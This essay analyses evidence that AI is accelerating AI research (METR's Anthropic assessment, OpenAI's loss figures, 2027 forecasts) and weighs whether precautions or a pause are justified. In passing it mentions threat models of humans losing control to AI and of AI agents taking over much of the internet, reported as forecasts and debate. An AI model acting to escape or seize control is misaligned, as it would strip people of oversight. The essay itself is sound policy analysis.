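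The timing also fits, because the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Anthropic's own figures show that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. One researcher told METR that staff had found promising ideas "because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

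Ruling out causes is a sensible way to reason, but it works only if the list of possible causes is complete. METR admits that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and that these probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders can't check the list.

The AI Futures Project turned METR's two estimates into a single number, the speed-up due to AI alone. Speed-ups from different causes multiply, so a simple way to do this is:

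speed-up due to AI = (overall speed-up)^(AI's share)

If the overall speed-up is 2 and AI's share is 80%, this gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which matches the group's figure. The result is sensitive to both inputs:

| Overall speed-up | If AI's share is 80% | If AI's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 (Ord's reading) | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 (METR's best guess) | 1.74 | 1.41 |
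| 3 (METR's high figure) | 2.41 | 1.73 |

### OpenAI's loss

Later in November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave figures for a different measurement, the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and the loss measures how badly the model then predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which is equivalent on average to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 reached 0.91, or 2.5 tokens. A recent model reached 0.76, or 2.1 tokens, and began to solve open problems in mathematics.

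OpenAI's plot of these losses shows a steep acceleration in 2026, but progress on this measure had been unusually slow before then. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, mostly through reasoning and later stages of training, whose effects the loss doesn't capture. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly due to how the loss was measured, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

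OpenAI also explains the change differently. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only "in a smaller part to automation", though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. OpenAI's figures support METR's claim that progress has sped up, but Pachocki's explanation gives some reason to doubt that AI is responsible for most of the speedup at Anthropic. However, Anthropic may be further ahead than OpenAI in using AI for research.

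### The forecast for 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is a "top-expert-dominating" AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is close to superintelligence, although the AI needn't be better by a wide margin. All the group's forecasters think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that the second system will exist before 2028.

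The forecasters used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
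| Use the group's August model, but keep only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

These are less independent than they look, because nearly all of them use data from the same company over roughly the same year. If Anthropic's staff overrate their tools, or the index overstates progress, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

The earliest date deserves the most suspicion. In August even the most aggressive version of the model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. The group discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimates and used the rest to forecast what came next. That would be right if METR's estimates were certain, but they could be wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of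 the time if it weren't. Its report would then raise the chance that the speed-up is real from 4% to only 25%.

The forecasters could reasonably reply that they never trusted the model that much, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had described faster progress before METR did. But if the model was badly wrong about November, it isn't clear why anyone should trust its few surviving runs about February. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake and could not reach a strong conclusion.

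### Responsive or unstable?

The group's dates have moved a long way in both directions. In *AI 2027*, its scenario from April 2025, AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Around January 2026 the group pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034. In August Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Three different methods had given similar dates for an Automated Coder, the milestone before the superhuman researcher, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecasts were robust. Less than three months later, they concluded that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

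These last two comparisons don't quite contradict each other, because a company can be behind on what its models can do but ahead on how much they help with research. But the forecasts clearly weren't robust, even though the methods agreed in August.

Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but there is a rough test for whether they do so too much. If someone's probabilities are sound and start at *p*, the squares of all their changes until the question is settled should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, then 10%, then 50%. The expected total is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The first two squared changes are 0.04 and 0.16, and the last step, from 50% to either 0% or 100%, will add another 0.25. The total will be 0.45, more than twice the expected amount.

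That can happen by bad luck on one question, and the AI Futures Project's record on superintelligence covers only one. Its forecasters lengthened their timeline when progress looked slow and shortened it when progress looked fast, as people who respond to evidence do. They also published the November forecast in a hurry and said so. A reader can fairly take that forecast as evidence about whether to lengthen or shorten a timeline, and give much less weight to the size of the change.

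### Tadepalli's objections and the replies

Tadepalli mainly objects to the forecast's final step, from automated research to superintelligence, which METR didn't study. One obstacle Tadepalli mentions is the difficulty of collecting data from fields outside AI. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that a superhuman researcher could build better systems and would quickly produce one that was superhuman at everything else. This is Good's old argument, and METR's report provides little evidence for or against it, so people who already doubted this step had little reason to change their minds.

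Tadepalli's objection about computing power concerns how much of the speedup is due to AI. Companies use computing power to train their final models and to run the many smaller experiments that show how to train them. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause, but Tadepalli notes that it did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. He thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. In a model built by Greenblatt, doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

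On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.24 is about 31% of a doubling. For extra computing power to explain half of METR's speed-up, Anthropic would have to have used roughly three times its usual amount for experiments. That is possible, but nobody outside the company knows how much it used. If Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could credit the gain to AI. The need for chips would still matter for a forecast, because a company can't keep shifting more of them to experiments forever.

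Tadepalli also rejects the staff's estimates of their own speed-up. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, Anthropic employees clicked emoji to show how much faster the latest model made them, and the average reached 12 times in October. Tadepalli had earlier used a lower figure, 7 times, to explain METR's result. He calculated that a 7-times speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep using the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that such answers imply researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%.

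The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI asked about losing the newest models, not about losing AI altogether. But other evidence supports Tadepalli's general point. In April, when Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, Greenblatt put the real figure at about 1.55 times in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a higher estimate from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors were merging, which was eight times as much per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

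METR itself called the Slack polls very weak evidence. Tadepalli's criticism therefore weakens his own earlier explanation of the report, and the AI Futures Project's method of extending staff estimates, more than it weakens METR's conclusion.

Finally, Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models are now competitive with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Tadepalli, like many others, had expected those two companies to stay ahead because they had better internal models to do research with. DeepMind's published figures on research automation also look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help were now decisive, the company with the most of it should be extending its lead. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models. It may also have had other advantages, so its catching up is modest evidence against a runaway lead and weaker evidence against the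 claim that AI is speeding up research.

Mowshowitz accepts METR's findings but not the whole forecast. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks anyone who gives superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance is clearly mistaken, and he worries that others now treat it as the expected outcome. His view seems a better reading of the evidence than the February date, though his estimate is a judgement and not derived from a model.

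### Evidence that only insiders can see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose that they relied on the removed material. Researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit the evidence together, and METR concedes in its summary that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

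Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster. This is plausible, and it means the public is least likely to see the best evidence.

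Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. In August the company reported publicly that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR later calculated from the private numbers that the figure was 1.97, so the statement was true, but few readers would have guessed how close the company was to the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold, a judgement based partly on what it expected from future models.

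There are some reasons to trust METR. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they do give it access to their models and credits for using them. Its team hadn't expected a large acceleration, so wishful thinking doesn't explain the result. But its members disagreed with one another, and the companies choose who examines them. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own risk staff. METR may now dispute redactions in public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, though it still can't reveal what they cover.

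Outsiders can check the scores of released models. Tadepalli checked them before he wrote his objections, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced of it. Outsiders can also compare loss figures when companies publish them. Microsoft followed OpenAI and reported 0.819 for its own model on the same text. Several people have called on Anthropic to publish its figure too, but Mowshowitz thinks securities law may prevent this until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends. The public has to rely on METR's account of the 80%, the internal experiments and the absence of bottlenecks. METR isn't confident about the bottlenecks, since its view of them changed several times during the investigation.

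### What to look for in 2027

If a large training run and extra experiments gave Anthropic a one-off lift, its pace on the capabilities index should fall back towards the old rate. If AI is speeding up its own development in a loop, the pace should rise well above 2. A steady 2 would be harder to interpret. It would fit the AI Futures Project's simplest extrapolation, which doesn't need any further acceleration, but it would suggest that the loop is weak.

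Anthropic's figures on research automation provide a sharper test. Benjamin Todd extrapolates from them that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and may be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. If Claude is still doing only about a quarter of the work in summer 2027, that would count against the forecast. OpenAI's own target for an AI researcher is March 2028, later than most of the group's dates. Anthropic could easily get more evidence by asking its researchers how many colleagues they would give up to keep their AI tools. An answer close to Tadepalli's 98% would be hard for Todd to explain away, while one near OpenAI's 40% would support him.

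Revenue is public but easy to misread. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The total grew faster because Anthropic became a larger part of it, not because either Anthropic or OpenAI sped up. Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year all along, and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold. Only continued 10-fold growth at Anthropic's present size would be a new sign of acceleration.

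None of these observations would show that an automated researcher leads to superintelligence. The most relevant evidence on that question would come from work that is hard to grade, such as the open-ended research projects on which agents did so badly this year. If models improve at such work as quickly as they do on benchmarks, Tadepalli's strongest objection will be much weaker.

A deliberate slowdown could make all these tests inconclusive. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no slowdown, but Dario Amodei called for one in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If the companies do slow down and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, both sides could claim to have been right.

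## Who bears the burden of proof when the stakes are high?

Governments and companies have to decide whether to slow AI down without waiting until 2027 to see who was right. Many sceptics think believers haven't justified a slowdown, because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Once someone has explained what "extraordinary" means, that is a good rule for deciding what to believe, but it is a poor guide to action because it ignores how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

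### From miracles to flying saucers

Carl Sagan popularised the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*, while discussing claims such as levitation and alien visits. *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) traces it back through Laplace to eighteenth-century arguments about miracles. Hume wrote in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* that he would believe a witness to a miracle only if the witness being wrong would be even more miraculous. Bayes' rule involves the same kind of comparison. An extraordinary claim has low prior odds, and extraordinary evidence has a large likelihood ratio, meaning it is much more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim with a prior probability of 10% needs a likelihood ratio of 9 to reach even odds, while one with a prior of one in a thousand needs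 a ratio of 999.

Evidence that strong can look ordinary. Laplace imagined an urn of a million balls, only one of them black. If a witness who is right 99% of the time reports that someone drew the black ball, the likelihood ratio is 99, but the chance that the ball was black is still only about 1 in 10,000. Now suppose every ball has its own number, and the same witness reports number 738,201. That draw was just as improbable, yet we should be 99% sure of it, because a mistaken witness could have given any of 999,999 wrong numbers and was very unlikely to give this one.

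As the philosopher Robert Larmer explains, evidence of any type can be extraordinary if it is strong enough. A program's line-by-line check of a proof is a mundane type of evidence, but such programs almost never pass a false proof, so a successful check could settle the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open for more than 160 years.

### What makes a claim extraordinary?

People often call superintelligence extraordinary because it sounds strange. Even Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, called his own forecast of superintelligence by 2030 "a wild claim". A former believer writing at The Deep Dish was embarrassed that fellow sceptics mostly argued that the idea sounded like science fiction or a new religion.

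But how strange a claim sounds depends on what a person is used to. McMahon's *Carl Sagan was wrong* repeats the old calculation that everyone inhales a few molecules of Julius Caesar's last breath every minute. That breath contained about ten thousand billion billion molecules, and they have had two thousand years to spread. Someone who finds the calculation absurd has probably underestimated how many molecules a breath contains.

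Conflict with known science is a better reason for a low prior. Deming would call a claim extraordinary only if a mass of evidence directly contradicts it. People have seen countless stones fall, so the claim that a stone hung in the air would qualify. The claim that an aeroplane could fly never did, he argues, because stones have no wings or engines and so their falling isn't evidence against it. By this standard, superintelligence wouldn't qualify either, since nobody has built the relevant machines and watched them fail.

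Deming's standard is too generous, though. He thinks that changing one feature of an experiment cancels the record of past failures, so every new design for a perpetual-motion machine would deserve fresh consideration. We can reject those designs without testing them because the laws of thermodynamics also apply to machines that nobody has built, but no equally well-established law limits intelligence to the human level.

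The best argument for what Williams calls default scepticism comes from history. If farming and industry are the only past changes on this scale, there have been two in about 10,000 years, and any given three years had roughly a 1 in 1,700 chance of starting one. That figure is too low for the present, because machines can now prove famous theorems, which was true in hardly any other three-year period. A fairer comparison is with other times when a new technology looked very powerful. Steam, electricity, nuclear power, computers and the internet all mattered enormously, but none of them remade the world economy within three years of being shown to work. Laplace's rule of succession then gives AI, the sixth case, a 1 in 7 chance of doing so, or about 14%. With ten earlier technologies instead of five, the chance would be 1 in 12.

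These lists are short and somewhat arbitrary, but they support a starting probability that is low, though not negligible. The argument also counts only against rapid change. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, Williams himself told Mounk that he expects a revolution at least as large as the industrial one, in much less time.

### How sure is sure enough?

In his 1953 paper *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence alone can't determine when a scientist should accept a hypothesis. No hypothesis is certain, so the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Declaring that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison requires much stronger evidence than declaring that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

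Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake "inductive risk", an idea Heather Douglas did much to revive. Douglas (2009), in *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, starts from the same gap between evidence and theory. She allows values to influence how much evidence is enough, but not to replace evidence. For example, the horror of human extinction may justify acting on weak evidence, but it doesn't make extinction any more likely.

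Critics reply that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's argument had flaws, but maintains that people who advise governments can't avoid value judgements in practice. AI forecasts give some support to both sides. A forecaster can say "20%" without any opinion about how bad superintelligence would be. But an adviser who turns the 20% into "experts don't expect it" has in effect decided that a one-in-five chance is small enough to ignore, which nobody would decide if it were the chance of a bridge collapsing.

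Sagan thought the burden of proof should fall on whoever makes a proposal. Someone who predicts superintelligence is making one, but so is a company that plans to build it. We expect a drug company to show that its product is safe rather than waiting for patients to prove that it is poisonous.

A September commentary, Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, applied Sagan's maxim to Amodei's warning that AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Its own historical example suggests instead that the people building a technology should investigate a possible catastrophe before anyone has proved that it would happen. In 1942, physicists working towards the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others among them calculated that it would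 not, and the first test went ahead three years later.

AI companies can't copy this exactly, because nobody has equations for how a superintelligence would behave. Demanding the same standard of proof from them might amount to a permanent ban, and anyone who proposes a ban has to justify its downsides too.

### When a precaution pays for itself

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20. If the loss has probability *p*, the precaution saves 20*p* on average, which is more than it costs when *p* is above 1/20, or 5%. For any cost *C* and loss *L*, if the precaution removes a fraction *e* of the risk, it is worth taking when:

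*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

| Precaution against a loss of 20 | Worth taking if the loss is more likely than |
|---|---|
| Costs 1 and always works | 5% |
| Costs 1 and works half the time | 10% |
| Costs 1 and works one time in ten | 50% |
| Costs 6 and always works | 30% |

A person can therefore think a disaster very unlikely and still pay to prevent it, as anyone with a smoke alarm does.

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell complains that when other philosophers dismiss the risk from AI, he often can't tell whether they consider it negligible or just not worth acting on. He argues that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. One reader of *The basic argument for AI safety*, where Chappell made the same argument, objected that superintelligence could come in any of many decades, so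 each one has only a tiny chance. But this treats the present decade as if it were chosen at random. Even then, an equal chance for each of a hundred decades would be 1% per decade, half the rate implied by Chappell's minimum.

### What Erdil and Kokotajlo agree on

On 27 November Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed about a lot. They differed mainly over the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel summarised Erdil's figure as around 20% (Erdil said 10 to 20%) and Kokotajlo's as above 50%.

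Erdil doubts that AI systems with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data could keep making research more efficient for long enough to fit, say, ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably speed up a lot.

They agreed that this was not a huge difference. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise Erdil's probability from 20% to 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which makes the two men sound further apart than they are about the next three years. Both think the world needs a sensible plan, and that antagonising China is a mistake if the plan might need a global treaty.

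They don't agree about pausing. Kokotajlo thinks humans will probably lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Part of the reason may be that an intelligence explosion isn't itself the loss. They also disagreed about how well AI systems far more powerful than people would treat them. Suppose (these figures are invented) that Erdil gives disaster a 25% chance if there is an explosion, and Kokotajlo gives it 80%:

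- Erdil: 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%
- Kokotajlo: 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%

Erdil would then be exactly at the threshold for the cheapest precaution in the table, while Kokotajlo would willingly pay 6.

Paul Christiano, who sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, also wants action on less than even odds. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if their models were going wrong.

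### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

With a large enough loss, the formula justifies almost any precaution against almost anything. If the loss is 20 million instead of 20, the threshold falls to 1 in 20 million, and nobody can tell that probability from 1 in 20 billion. Homeland Security News Wire complains that once the calculation includes human extinction, nearly any sacrifice to prevent it looks tolerable.

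This is a strong objection to acting on minute probabilities, partly because they often support opposite actions. A ban on AI might prevent extinction, or it might delay the cure for a plague that causes it. If both chances are guesses of around one in a million, comparing them can't settle whether to ban AI. The objection is much weaker against probabilities of 5 or 20%, but those figures need a basis. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10%, and Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complained that hardly anyone asked where such figures came from. The complaint is fair, because if the true chance were 5% rather than 10%, the cheapest precaution would only just break even, and if it were 1%, the precaution wouldn't be worth taking.

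Precautions can also fail or do harm. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) describes how King Æthelred the Unready faced a Viking army in 1009. The king had ordered a vast fleet, but part of it went rogue and raided England's south coast, and the rest was lost trying to stop it. He then organised three days of fasting and prayer, and the Vikings went on to burn Oxford. Robbins uses the story to mock visions of the apocalypse, but the Viking threat was real, so the story works better as a warning about bad precautions.

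Sarma and colleagues describe several ways AI rules could backfire. Compliance costs might protect large companies from small competitors, limits on open models might concentrate power in a few laboratories, and badly written restrictions might block AI tools used for defence. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers would never attempt because of such rules. Sarma and colleagues also point out that a 20% forecast is little help in judging whether a given policy would lower that probability, even though the formula depends on this.

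Robbins's main complaint is that elites are obsessed with the end of the world while most people have bigger problems. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that today's AI systems could speed up a crisis and overload leaders with information until someone makes a fatal mistake. Officials have limited time, so attention to superintelligence can crowd out such problems. But some precautions help with both. Rules that keep AI from rushing a nuclear decision would be useful this year, and even more useful if AI became much more capable.

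### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for precautions like that. Military planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and RAND advises treating AI the same way, by planning for several scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to handle. Hiring officials who understand the technology, testing models independently and setting up forums for international coordination would all be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

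Security rules should take effect as soon as a model has a dangerous ability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, but governments have to start setting up the programmes years earlier.

This is sensible advice, and Erdil and Kokotajlo could both follow most of it. It doesn't settle their dispute about pausing, because a major slowdown has large downsides and makes sense only if powerful AI is close. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their preparations wouldn't be ready in time if the shortest timelines are right. They also count keeping America's competitive advantage among the goals that make sense in every scenario, but that goal may be hard to combine with the treaty that Erdil and Kokotajlo think the world might need.

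They advise against tripwires that would trigger a policy automatically, because people argue about what a milestone means when AI reaches it. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and that no single milestone changed policy much. But these disputes could equally be a reason for governments to agree in advance on which results would make them act.
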